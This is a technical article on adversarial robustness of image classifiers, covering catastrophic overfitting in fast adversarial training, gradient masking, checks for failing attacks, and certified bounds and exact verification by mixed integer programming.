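Suppose the attack changes a single pixel and a step of size t raises the loss by t − 5t². The increase is largest at t = 0.1.

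| Step | Rise in loss | Slope after ÷ slope before | PertAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0375 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.09 | 0.0495 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 0.0375 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.0625 | −1.5 | −1 |

At 0.09, PertAlign does not show that the slope has nearly vanished. The example becomes abnormal only when the step exceeds 0.2, twice the best step. This may be why the share of abnormal examples changed late in the traced run.

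With thousands of pixels, Hp is almost never exactly parallel to g, but it can come close. After adversarial fine-tuning, the top eigenvector had an average cosine of 0.90 with the gradient. If that eigenvector accounted for all the curvature, the part of Hp at right angles to g would have only 44% of the length of Hp, and PertAlign would depend on the square of that part's length. In the observed collapses, however, PertAlign fell towards 0 rather than −1, so the gradient had turned towards a right angle with its original direction, and the blind spot did not hide the collapses.

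In a two-class linear model, both cosines are always 1 because the gradient has the same direction everywhere. Unlike Hessian eigenvalues, they don't depend on the model's confidence.

### From a warning to a step size

Teymourian and colleagues use a related quantity to choose the step. For a quadratic loss that curves downwards along p, the best step size is

$$\alpha^*=\frac{\alpha}{1-r},\qquad r=\frac{p^\top g'}{\|g\|_1},$$

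where g′ is the gradient after a step of size α. The ratio r is the slope along the step afterwards divided by the slope before, so it detects exactly the curvature that PertAlign misses. In the one-pixel example, every row gives the correct answer of 0.1.

Their training method, SORA, uses a rougher version. It replaces α in the numerator with a constant 0.02, caps the result at 2ε, smooths r over many batches and applies the resulting step size to the next batch. Each pixel then moves by a random amount between zero and that size. At ε = 8/255 the cap applies whenever r is above 0.68, so the method shortens its steps only after the slope has dropped by about a third.

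On CIFAR-10, SORA used the largest allowed step almost throughout, so the adaptive rule can have done little to prevent a collapse there. The random starts and step sizes more likely prevented it. On PathMNIST, a set of small colour images of colorectal tissue, the step size kept changing. Removing the adaptive rule lowered accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing the random step sizes left it at 45.35%.

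### Why does noise help?

Random starts offer a way to test explanations of the collapse. Wong and colleagues suggested that they help by making the training examples more diverse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed instead that they make the perturbations smaller, which keeps the linear approximation more accurate. After clipping, the average squared change per pixel is

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}.$$

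The table shows this formula's results for the runs in the first table that used random starts. It also gives the share of pixels that end exactly at the limit, which is 100% for plain FGSM.

| Step size | Typical change per pixel | Pixels at the limit | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 6.5/255 | 50% | 44.01% |
| 10/255 | 7.1/255 | 62.5% | 46.06% |
| 16/255 | 8/255 | 100% | 0.00% |

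These runs fit both explanations, because the perturbations become larger and more predictable at the same time. Andriushchenko and Flammarion separated the two and found that diverse perturbations were not necessary. When they trained with plain FGSM, using a fixed step of 7/255 with no randomness and stopping early, robust accuracy was 45.35%, against 45.60% with random starts. When they forced PGD-10 to end at corners of the box during training, accuracy stayed at about 50.6%.

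Small perturbations are not necessary to prevent collapse either. de Jorge and colleagues added random noise of up to 2ε to each pixel, took a full FGSM step from there and did not clip the result. If the noise and the step are uncorrelated, the typical change per pixel is about 12/255, or 1.5 times the change in plain FGSM. Training didn't collapse in their experiments, even at large ε, and the final loss surface showed no distortion. Heavy noise does not work everywhere, though. On PathMNIST, Teymourian and colleagues measured 18.84% accuracy under PGD-10 with the recommended settings. Halving the step raised it to 37.08% but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.73% to 39.84%.

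*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proposes that random starts help a network *recover* when it begins to collapse. Its main test used FGSM training without random starts, but switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began. The network repeatedly collapsed and recovered, and ended up robust, whereas ordinary training with random starts collapsed permanently after about 15,000 batches. The switching method has to run PGD to detect a collapse, and Teymourian and colleagues suggest PertAlign as a trigger that needs far less computation.

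These remedies all stop the network from lowering its training loss just by bending the loss down at one predictable point. They do this by keeping the step short enough for the linear prediction to hold, varying where the step lands, or taking extra steps that find the ridge.

### A collapse in slow motion

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse in much finer detail. Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM. Every 100 batches, Pan saved the weights and a running average of them, which moved 0.05% of the way towards the current weights at each update.

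Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.82 to 0.00. More frequent checkpoints, saved every 25 batches, showed that the drop took about 75 batches.

The measurements gave a short warning. In three runs measured every 50 batches, the cosine between the two attack directions declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell. Computing this cosine requires a PGD attack, so it takes more computation than PertAlign. No statistic computed once per pass gave a consistent warning. Changes in the variance and autocorrelation of the training curves preceded only 3 of 11 collapses in a public benchmark, and gaps of 15 points between FGSM and PGD accuracy also occurred in healthy runs.

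Finer measurements of two runs showed the variance of the cosine rising by a factor of 150 to 280 over the last 3,000 batches before the drop. That would be a much longer warning, but both runs collapsed, so they can't show how often such a rise would be a false alarm.

A weak attack can fail to detect the failure. Under PGD with three steps of 2/255, measured robust accuracy rose to 86%. This attack moves a pixel by at most 6/255 from its starting point, and the collapsed network of Teymourian and colleagues was very accurate after FGSM steps of about that size. The attack may therefore have crossed the ridge and stopped in the low-loss region beyond it.

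The images failed at different times, with about 16% of the initially robust ones failing at least 100 batches before the median image. These early failures tended to be images on which the correct class had only a small lead. Images failed in a similar order in a second, independent run.

### Drifting weights or a failing attack?

Pan's explanation concerns the network's weights. Let w be the current weights and w̄ their running average. Pan measured the training loss and robustness along the line between them,

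$$w(s)=\bar w+s\,(w-\bar w),\qquad 0\le s\le1,$$

and recomputed the training attack at each point. For pairs saved after the collapse, accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69% to 77% of its value along the line, while the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level. Pan concludes that training exerts almost no force along this direction, so the weights drift along it under random noise and nothing pulls them back.

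A failing attack would also produce the flat training loss. If the worst-case loss rises while the measured loss stays flat, the attack's shortfall, which is the gap between the two, must have grown by the same amount. Pan's measurement shows no barrier between the robust and the collapsed weights, but it does not show that training reached the collapsed weights by chance.

For plain FGSM, Pan's other results suggest that they did not. The running average kept 44% to 46% accuracy during the collapse, but Pan reports that a persistent bias in the drift later shifts the average too. Abnormal examples could supply such a bias, because each training step on them leads to further distortion.

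The theoretical argument for averaging is also weaker than it looks, because averaging delays random drift more than it removes it. Pan argues that the drift cancels in the average while the weights themselves drift further and further, but the running average of a random walk also drifts, with a third of the walk's variance. In the benchmark's 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs, the averaged weights collapsed 6 to 24 passes after the unaveraged weights in four runs and never collapsed during training in the other seven. On CIFAR-100, the averaged weights collapsed in all nine runs with usable records.

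Pan's remedy resets the weights to their average when PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. The reset is triggered by the collapse itself, so it gives no early warning. With plain FGSM training, the remedy reached only 38.34% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as the averaged weights without any reset.

The reset safeguard worked better with a training method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Two of four runs collapsed without resets, and none collapsed with them. Average accuracy under AutoAttack with resets was 50.45%, compared with 50.49% for PGD training with averaged weights. But only one of the four runs triggered a reset. Another run that had collapsed without the safeguard survived with it despite never being reset, and Pan notes that adding measurements can by itself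 change which runs collapse.

The direct evidence for the reset therefore comes mainly from one random seed, where timing was critical. A threshold of 8 points led to 50.61% accuracy, while a threshold of 10 triggered the reset one pass later, when the average had already deteriorated, and led to 7.94%. Resetting at the 18th pass without a detector gave 49.99%, so the reset can work without a warning if the right time is already known.

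### A warning is not an explanation

PertAlign can fall before robust accuracy does because a gradient can change direction before any prediction changes. Teymourian and colleagues describe a stage, a few batches before the collapse, when the loss near an image is already strongly curved but the network still classifies the whole neighbourhood correctly. The fall in PertAlign is therefore an early part of the collapse, and it doesn't explain why the loss began to curve.

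Forcing the gradients to stay aligned is a stronger test of whether bending causes the collapse, and the results are mixed. On CIFAR-10, the gradient-alignment penalty prevented the collapse. On PathMNIST, Teymourian and colleagues tried five strengths of this penalty and reached at most 8.65% accuracy under PGD-10, compared with 44.21% for the ELLE penalty. Keeping the loss straight can therefore work on PathMNIST, but aligning gradients at random points may not constrain the direction of the attack enough.

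A bent loss surface also doesn't explain how a collapsed network classifies attacked images correctly. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, one group of FGSM-trained networks classified 36.61% of unaltered test images correctly but 88.21% after FGSM. The attack must have added information about the correct label. FGSM uses that label to compute the gradient, so a network can learn to infer the label from the pattern of the gradient's signs.

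Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) develop this idea in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, where they compare the perturbations to backdoor triggers. They added a training term that pushed each perturbation away from the average pattern for its class. At ε = 16/255 with random starts, final accuracy under PGD-10 was 33.99% with this term and 0.00% without it. Fine-tuning a collapsed network on unaltered images restored some robustness, but the network tended to collapse again. This recurrence is easier to explain if training keeps reinforcing the shortcut than if the weights had drifted into collapse by chance.

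Lin similarly attributes the collapse to "pseudo-robust shortcuts" and disrupts them by perturbing the weights during training. Zhao and colleagues stabilise training by penalising unusually large or small weights. Changes to the step, the noise or the loss also prevent the collapse, so the success of these methods doesn't show that the original cause lies in the weights. The accounts are largely compatible. The attack's failure explains why the training loss doesn't rise, the label information explains the high accuracy under FGSM, and Pan's measurements show how short the path through the weights is.

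Training can also collapse without these warning signs. In one of Pan's collapsed runs, the cosine between the attack directions was still 0.854 at the end of training, and accuracy under PGD-10 on the held-out images was 59.2%. But on the test images, accuracy was 25.6% under 50 steps of PGD and 7.57% under AutoAttack.

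## When do the tests give false reassurance?

An attack can fail either because the model classifies every allowed image correctly or because its gradients do not lead to the images it gets wrong. The second case, gradient masking, takes at least two forms, which have nearly opposite effects on curvature, FOSC and gradient alignment.

### Flat losses and rugged losses

In the flat form, the loss hardly changes around the image and the gradient is tiny. Softmax can cause this without any help. Let q be the total probability of the wrong classes. Let R be the greatest length of the difference between the correct logit's input gradient and another logit's. Inside one linear region of a ReLU network with n inputs, the gradient g, the largest Hessian eigenvalue and FOSC for a box then satisfy

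$$\|g\|\le qR,\qquad \lambda_{\max}\le qR^2,\qquad c\le 2\varepsilon\sqrt n\,qR .$$

The first bound holds because g is a weighted sum of those differences, with weights that add up to q. The second holds because the curvature is a variance of slopes, and that variance can't exceed the average squared distance from the correct class's slope. All three quantities approach zero as q does.

Suppose a classifier with ten classes and linear logits gives the correct class a lead of 2 over each of the others. The adversary can change the lead over only one class, but by up to 3, which is enough to cause a misclassification. Multiplying every logit by a constant k changes no prediction, so the same adversarial examples work in every row of the table.

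| k | Probability of correct class | FOSC at original image | Curvature towards worst corner × squared distance | Rise in loss at that corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.9996 | 0.0007 | 0.010 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.99999998 | 0.00000006 | 0.000002 | 10 |
| 50 | almost exactly 1 | 0 after rounding | 0 after rounding | 50 |

A curvature test and a stationarity test at the original image both give better results with each row, even though the loss they miss grows. PGD still works in the first three rows because it uses only the signs of the gradient, which are correct however small the gradient is. In the last row, the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and because the sign of zero is zero, PGD never leaves the original image.

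In the rugged form, the gradient is large but changes direction over distances shorter than the attack's steps. For example, let a change of δ to a single pixel raise the loss by

$$10\,\delta+0.05\sin(1000\,\delta),\qquad |\delta|\le0.03 .$$

The first term is a steady slope and the second a small ripple. PGD with steps of 0.0075 moves from 0 to 0.0075 and then to 0.015, where the ripple reverses the slope, and from then on it alternates between 0.0075 and 0.015. The largest rise it finds is 0.18, while the maximum is 0.32. This time the problem is visible in the measurements, since the curvature reaches 50,000, successive gradients have opposite signs, and FOSC is 0.61 at one point and 1.26 at the other.

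But FOSC's warning depends on the step size. If the attack halves its steps until it settles, it ends on top of a ripple with a rise of 0.19, where FOSC is zero.

### Ballot scanners with zero gradients

Gradients also round to zero in practice, in undefended networks. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained classifiers to detect filled-in bubbles on scanned ballots. For one mark, their ResNet-20 produced logits of 49.2 and −48.6, so the exact probability of the wrong class was about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³. Standard 32-bit arithmetic stores numbers at full precision only down to about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, and the computed probability and the gradient were both zero. With two classes, the smaller probability falls below that limit when the logits differ by more than about 87. A similar-looking mark with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 still had a usable gradient.

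When the training data contained only clearly filled and clearly blank bubbles, the ResNet-20 had a zero gradient at the first step of PGD for all 1,000 bubbles tested. A small convolutional network had a zero gradient for all 500 filled bubbles but for none of the blank ones, and a linear classifier had no zero gradients. Random starts do not reliably fix this, because the gradient can still be zero after the first step.

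Mahmood and colleagues then ran AutoAttack's version of PGD with two losses. The first was cross-entropy, and the second was the wrong class's logit minus the correct class's. The second loss doesn't pass through softmax, so softmax can't shrink its gradient. The table gives robust accuracy at four values of ε.

| Network and training data | Loss | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
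| ResNet-20, clear bubbles | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Lead | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, ambiguous marks added | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| | Lead | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, ambiguous marks added | Cross-entropy | 100% | 49.2% | 0% | 45.3% |
| | Lead | 100% | 49.5% | 0% | 0% |

At 255/255 the attacker can replace the whole image, so any accuracy above zero means the attack has failed. A masked model may still be robust, since the first ResNet-20 kept 99.5% accuracy at 16/255 against the attack that worked. The second ResNet-20 had no robustness at any of these values. A zero gradient therefore shows that the test is worthless, but not whether a better test would find the model robust.

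### Comparing attacks with one another

Several rows of that table break rules that a working attack should obey. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists five warning signs of this kind. The last column of the table below adds what happens when the gradient is exactly zero.

| Warning sign | Why it suggests a failing attack | With a zero gradient |
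|---|---|---|
| A single-step attack beats an iterated one | More steps should find a higher loss, so the iterated attack is probably stuck | No warning, since neither attack moves |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | The white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker knows, and more | Warning, if the black-box attack finds adversarial examples |
| An attack with an unlimited budget sometimes fails | It could turn the image into one from another class | Warning |
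| Random sampling succeeds where gradients fail | A search with gradients should do better than 100,000 random guesses | Warning only if adversarial examples are common |
| A larger budget doesn't help | The larger threat set contains the smaller one | Warning |

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for masking that follows from a defence's design. Some defences contained steps without a useful derivative, some added randomness, and others used computations so long that gradients vanished or exploded. To attack them, they replaced the faulty derivatives with approximations, averaged gradients over the randomness, or rewrote the problem in other variables. These attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially, and reduced four to 0% accuracy. The adversarial training of Mądry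 and colleagues withstood the attacks with 47% accuracy, and its original evaluation had included all of these checks.

A failed check shows that some attack did worse than it should have, but a model can pass all five checks because every attack tried was weak. Athalye and colleagues cautioned that the list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat it as sufficient, according to Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Popovic and colleagues studied defences that inject random noise and concluded that the five signs can't be the basis of a conclusive test.

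Some good practices can hide a warning sign. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (Friedewald, Alla and colleagues, 2026), an audit of a small quantum classifier, compared PGD with gradient-free and random perturbations. At each budget, it also kept the strongest perturbation from the smaller budgets. This gives a tighter lower bound on the loss, but it also ensures that the loss never falls as the budget grows. The last check in the table is therefore informative only if the evaluator looks at the separate runs first.

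### The logit-pairing episode

Measured robustness can depend heavily on the attack's settings. In 2018, Kannan and colleagues proposed adversarial logit pairing, which adds a training penalty on the difference between a network's logits for an image and for its adversarial version. They reported that it raised ImageNet accuracy under PGD from 1.5% to 27.9%. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) reports that attacks under the same threat model, each aimed at a chosen wrong class, reduced such a network's accuracy to 0.6%.

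Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, judged this method less harshly. They found that it may provide some robustness, especially when combined with adversarial training, but much less than its inventors had claimed. Two faster variants, which need no adversarial examples, only made the attacker's optimisation harder. Mosbach and colleagues warned that results under PGD depend heavily on its parameters.

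### Looking inside the attack

The six indicators of Pintor and colleagues use the attack's own record to look for specific faults.

| Fault | Indicator | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | Approximate the faulty derivative |
| Unstable output | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points within 0.001 of the image | Average over the randomness or over nearby points |
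| Software error | The last point isn't adversarial but an earlier one was | Return the best point found |
| Search too short | The last ten steps supply 1% or more of the total improvement | Take more or longer steps |
| Wrong target | The attack fools a simplified copy of the model but not the model itself | Include every part of the defence |
| Poor local optimum | An attack with no distance limit fails | Change the loss |

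An evaluator checks the first two indicators on a small sample before running the full attack, and checks the last only if the attack still fails when nothing else is wrong. Pintor and colleagues used the indicators to find and correct faults in the evaluations of seven published defences. They also tested six models from a widely used benchmark and concluded that the robustness claims for these models might be unreliable.

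A software error in four popular libraries made PGD return its last point even if an earlier point was adversarial. AutoAttack returned the original image when it failed, which distorts any test that passes its output to a second model.

The indicator for a short search works well against very short attacks. If an attack takes only ten steps, the last ten steps supply all of its improvement, so the indicator flags the attack if it has made any progress. But the indicator only measures whether progress has stopped, so it also passes an attack that is stuck. In the ripple example, the best loss never improves after the second step, so a longer run would pass with a loss little more than half of the maximum. The test with no distance limit could catch this, if the evaluator runs it. Pintor and colleagues say that a stronger attack may still succeed when none of the indicators reports a fault.

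### TRADES with different random seeds

Masking can also appear by chance in a standard training method. TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training from 2019, minimises

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big).$$

CE is the cross-entropy on the unaltered image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the predicted probabilities change under attack. As in logit pairing, the KL term encourages similar outputs without using the correct label.

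In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100 with identical settings but different random seeds, and compared two of the runs in detail.

| Test | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| PGD-10 | 24.4% | 28.7% |
| AutoAttack's PGD, cross-entropy | 23.9% | 19.2% |
| AutoAttack's PGD, logit-based loss | 21.3% | 18.9% |
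| Square Attack | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| Full AutoAttack | 20.3% | 10.4% |

Anyone choosing between these networks by accuracy on unaltered images and under PGD-10 would pick the wrong one. The same mistake can happen within a training run, because researchers often keep the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy. The gradient-free Square Attack was much more successful against the unstable network than any gradient-based attack, which is the second warning sign above.

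To see how often this happens, Li and colleagues trained ten networks for each of several settings. They counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD-10 was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack.

| β | Batch 128, learning rate 0.01 | Batch 128, rate 0.05 | Batch 128, rate 0.1 | Batch 256, rate 0.1 | Batch 512, rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
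| 3 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Small batches, high learning rates and a low weight on the robust term make masking more likely. Masking may still occur in settings where the table shows zero, since ten clean runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%. With batches of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1, masking was rarer on CIFAR-10, affecting one of six runs at β = 1 and none at higher values. On Tiny ImageNet, it affected two of three runs at β = 1 and all three at β = 3. Lowering the learning rate during training didn't prevent masking at β = 1, where three CIFAR-100 networks averaged 28.8% accuracy under PGD-10 and 4.8% under AutoAttack.

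Li and colleagues followed two measurements during training. One was FOSC. The other was step-wise gradient cosine similarity (SGCS), which Lee and colleagues had introduced in 2021. For an attack with k steps, it compares the signs of the gradients gᵢ at every pair of steps:

$$\mathrm{SGCS}=\mathbb E\left[\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\cos\big(\mathrm{sign}\,g_i,\ \mathrm{sign}\,g_j\big)\right].$$

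If no component is zero, the cosine between two sign vectors is one minus twice the share of components that differ. An SGCS of 0.6 therefore means that the signs at two steps of the attack differ, on average, for a fifth of the input values.

In the unstable run, FOSC rose sharply around epoch 102 and SGCS fell in the same epoch, while accuracy under PGD-10, the usual validation score, barely changed. A plot of the loss around an image was jagged, so this was the rugged form of masking, which FOSC and SGCS detected but PGD-10 accuracy did not.

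Neither FOSC nor SGCS would be much use against the flat form. FOSC shrinks along with the gradient. SGCS ignores the gradient's length, so it would be a perfect 1 for the linear classifier with k = 10, and it is undefined once the gradient rounds to zero.

They think the network overfits to the perturbations used in training. In some passes, its accuracy was higher on attacked training images than on unaltered ones, as in the collapsed FGSM networks. Around the 102nd pass, the KL term's parameter gradient also spiked repeatedly, while the cross-entropy term's stayed fairly steady.

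Some runs recovered by themselves. In one, FOSC dropped to nearly zero during the 142nd pass, as accuracy on unaltered training images dipped slightly. Li and colleagues tried to trigger such a recovery deliberately. Whenever FOSC exceeded a threshold, they added random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next pass. They also excluded any checkpoint above the threshold from selection. When they used the same seeds as the unstable runs, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as in regular runs, and the gap to PGD-10 shrank from 14.7 points to 4.5. So FOSC detected the problem well enough to guide a repair here, though the experiment doesn't measure how often it would give a false alarm elsewhere.

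### Do the indicators predict overestimated robustness?

Few studies have tested masking detectors on models already known to have masking. *Auto-ART* reports such a test on 12 configurations. Its combined checks detected 11 of them (92%), and its "FOSC" score alone detected 75%. But this score is only the average length of the input gradient and ignores the threat set and where an attack stopped, so the ballot networks with zero gradients would get the best possible score. The developer also chose the threshold of 0.1 to reach that detection rate on the same 12 configurations.

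The score flagged two of ten models from the RobustBench leaderboard. One of these looks like a false alarm, because the network, from Wong and colleagues, has 43.21% accuracy under AutoAttack, only about three points below the PGD accuracy they had reported for their method.

Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) provide a more informative case in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*. They trained classifiers by reinforcement learning, rewarding the network when it guessed the correct class. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way kept 55.8% accuracy under PGD with a Euclidean radius of 7, compared with 5.0% after ordinary training. The gradients cast doubt on this apparent robustness. During the attack, the cosine between successive gradients was about −0.2 for the reinforcement-trained network and 0.8 for the ordinary one, and the reinforcement-trained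 network's gradients were about a sixth as long.

The poor gradient scores were accurate. When Zou and colleagues computed perturbations of the same size on the ordinary network and applied them to the reinforcement-learning network, the latter's accuracy was 8.3%. AutoAttack's components left the reinforcement-learning network with an accuracy between 12% and 17%, and the ordinary network with nearly the same.

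Comparing attacks over nested regions can also reveal false reassurance, without a second network. The standard CIFAR-10 box, whose corners are 1.74 from its centre, fits inside a ball of radius 2, so any adversarial example in the box is also in the ball. The reinforcement-learning network had 15.8% accuracy against PGD in the box but 69.1% against PGD in the larger ball. If both tests used the same trained network, the second attack missed adversarial examples for at least 53% of the images.

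Zou and colleagues attribute the difference to the sign operation, which discards the gradient's length. This can't be the whole explanation, because their Euclidean attack also discards the length when it rescales each gradient to length one. An ordinary ResNet-18 also kept 46.1% accuracy at radius 7, which they attribute to smoother internal representations. It seems more likely that the attack failed, since ordinary networks usually have almost no robust accuracy even at radius 0.5.

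A negative cosine doesn't prove masking, because an attack whose steps are too long can also bounce back and forth across a genuine maximum. A network with disrupted gradients can also still be robust. When Zou and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with adversarial training, the network kept 32.4% accuracy under Square Attack, compared with 19.6% for adversarial training alone.

Gradient disagreement is even harder to interpret when a defence creates it on purpose. In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) place a randomised set of small filters in front of a fixed classifier and train the filters so that their gradients are as close to perpendicular as possible. They argue that this isn't masking, because the gradients still exist and only point in different directions. Their theorem limits how well a perturbation computed for one filter works on the others. But an attacker can target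 all the filters together. With four perpendicular gradients of equal length, moving along their average raises each filter's loss half as fast as moving along that filter's own gradient.

On ImageNet, one of Guesmi and Shafique's networks kept 74.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, but that attacker knew the classifier and not the filters. They also report gains against attackers who know about the filters and average over them. Those tests matter far more here than any alignment score, which would be low whether or not the defence worked.

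## How do the measurements compare with formal guarantees?

While an attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, a certificate gives an upper bound, because it proves that no allowed perturbation goes higher. For accuracy the order reverses:

$$\text{certified accuracy}\ \le\ \text{true robust accuracy}\ \le\ \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

Most certificates for classifiers work with the logits. Let mᵢ be the correct class's lead over wrong class i. If a proof shows that every lead stays positive throughout the threat set, no attack can change the prediction. The same proof bounds the inner maximisation, because cross-entropy depends only on the leads:

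$$\ell=\log\Big(1+\sum_{i\ne y}e^{-m_i}\Big).$$

With ten classes and leads that provably never drop below 3, for example, the loss can't exceed 0.37 anywhere in the threat set.

A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is robust, and a model may have no adversarial examples even if an attempt to prove this fails. Curvature measurements have the same limitation as attacks, because an eigenvalue computed at one input can't exceed the largest eigenvalue in the threat set. Sampling therefore gives only a lower bound on the curvature, while a proof needs an upper bound.

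### How curvature brackets the maximum

Suppose that L limits how fast the input gradient changes within a Euclidean ball of radius ε around the image. Sinha and colleagues used such a limit to bound how far the loss can rise above its tangent. It also bounds how far the loss can fall below it, so for every allowed δ

$$\big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-g\cdot\delta\big|\ \le\ \tfrac L2\|\delta\|^2\ \le\ \tfrac12L\varepsilon^2,$$

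where g is the gradient at the original image. The straight-line prediction is highest at the end of a step of length ε along g, where it equals ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖. No allowed image can have a loss more than Lε²/2 above that value, and the loss at the end of the step is at most Lε²/2 below it. Therefore

$$\ell(x)+\varepsilon\|g\|-\tfrac12L\varepsilon^2\ \le\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta)\ \le\ \ell(x)+\varepsilon\|g\|+\tfrac12L\varepsilon^2 .$$

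The bracket has width Lε². With ε = 0.5 and L = 2, the width is 0.5, which is narrow enough to be informative. If the best provable bound is L = 1,000, the width is 250, whereas a network that guesses uniformly among ten classes has a loss of only 2.3. With that L, the radius ε would have to shrink to 0.022 to bring the width back to 0.5.

Running an attack gives a lower bound on the maximum loss without needing L. The upper bound does need L, and a sampled curvature is not a safe substitute. For example, the two-class logistic model with weights of length 4 has a curvature of 0.16 at an input that it classifies correctly with probability 0.99, but its curvature reaches 4 elsewhere. With ε = 0.5, using 0.16 as L gives 0.050, which is below the true maximum of 0.072. Using L = 4 gives a valid bound of 0.53. This is about seven times the true maximum, but it still shows that no perturbation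 within ε causes a misclassification, because a two-class model misclassifies only when its loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69.

Mustafa and colleagues proved a lower bound on the smallest fooling perturbation that depends on the largest Hessian norm anywhere in a ball. Their training method instead uses the norm at the data point, assuming that the function is nearly quadratic nearby. This is reasonable for a training penalty, but the resulting value is an estimate and no longer a certified bound.

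### What NP-hardness says about trained networks

Bounds are needed because the maximum itself is hard to compute. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) describe the verification problem for ReLU networks as NP-complete, a result from the 2017 work by Katz and others on the verifier Reluplex. Sinha and colleagues proved that the closely related task of finding a worst-case perturbation is NP-hard.

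The link to logic is fairly direct, because ReLU units can evaluate logical clauses. Give a network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable in a formula, with 1 meaning true. For the clause "u or not v or w", compute

$$\min\big(1,\ u+(1-v)+w\big),$$

which a ReLU unit can do because min(1, s) = 1 − max(0, 1 − s). When the inputs are 0 or 1, the result is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. Now add up the results for all C clauses and subtract min(u, 1 − u) for each variable u, which costs nothing only if the input is exactly 0 or 1. The total reaches C if and only if some assignment makes every clause true. The allowed inputs form a box with its centre at 0.5 and ε = 0.5, so an algorithm that always found the maximum over a box would also solve every such puzzle. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can do this for every network in a time that grows only polynomially with the network's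 size.

This result rules out a certifier that is both exact and fast on every ReLU network. It concerns the hardest networks that anyone could build, and nothing suggests that training on photographs produces networks that encode logic puzzles. It doesn't show that a particular trained network is hard to verify, or that PGD does badly on it. How hard trained networks are to verify is an empirical question.

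### Solving the inner maximisation exactly

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, gave an answer for small and medium-sized networks. A ReLU network is linear except for the choice that each unit makes between passing its input on and returning zero. They wrote each choice as a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If a unit has input x, known to lie between l and u, and output y, the constraints are

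$$y\ge0,\qquad y\ge x,\qquad y\le u\,a,\qquad y\le x-l(1-a).$$

Setting a = 0 forces y = 0, and setting a = 1 forces y = x. If l and u have the same sign, the unit is stable, meaning that the same case applies to every allowed image, so the unit doesn't need the variable a.

The solver uses a procedure called branch and bound. It first lets every a take any value between 0 and 1. This makes the problem linear and quick to solve, but the constraints then allow outputs that a unit cannot produce. With l = −1, u = 1 and x = 0, for example, the true output is 0 but the relaxed constraints allow anything up to 0.5. If the relaxed problem contains no misclassified image, the proof is complete. Otherwise the solver picks a unit, splits the problem into one case with a = 0 and one with a = 1 for that unit, and repeats the process on each.

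The number of cases can double with every unstable unit, so tight bounds l and u are essential. Tjeng and colleagues computed them with fast interval arithmetic and used slower linear programs only for units not yet shown to be stable. When they replaced l and u with a symmetric range, the average time per image rose from 3.5 seconds to more than an hour.

The table gives results for separately trained networks. Certified training minimises a proved upper bound on the worst-case loss instead of the loss under an attack. The third column also counts adversarial examples that the solver found. Where the third and fourth columns are equal, the solver settled every test image, so the accuracy is exact.

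| Network, ε and training | Accuracy under PGD | After the solver's search | Proved | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 0.1, adversarial | 90.97% | 90.26% | 90.26% | 3.7 |
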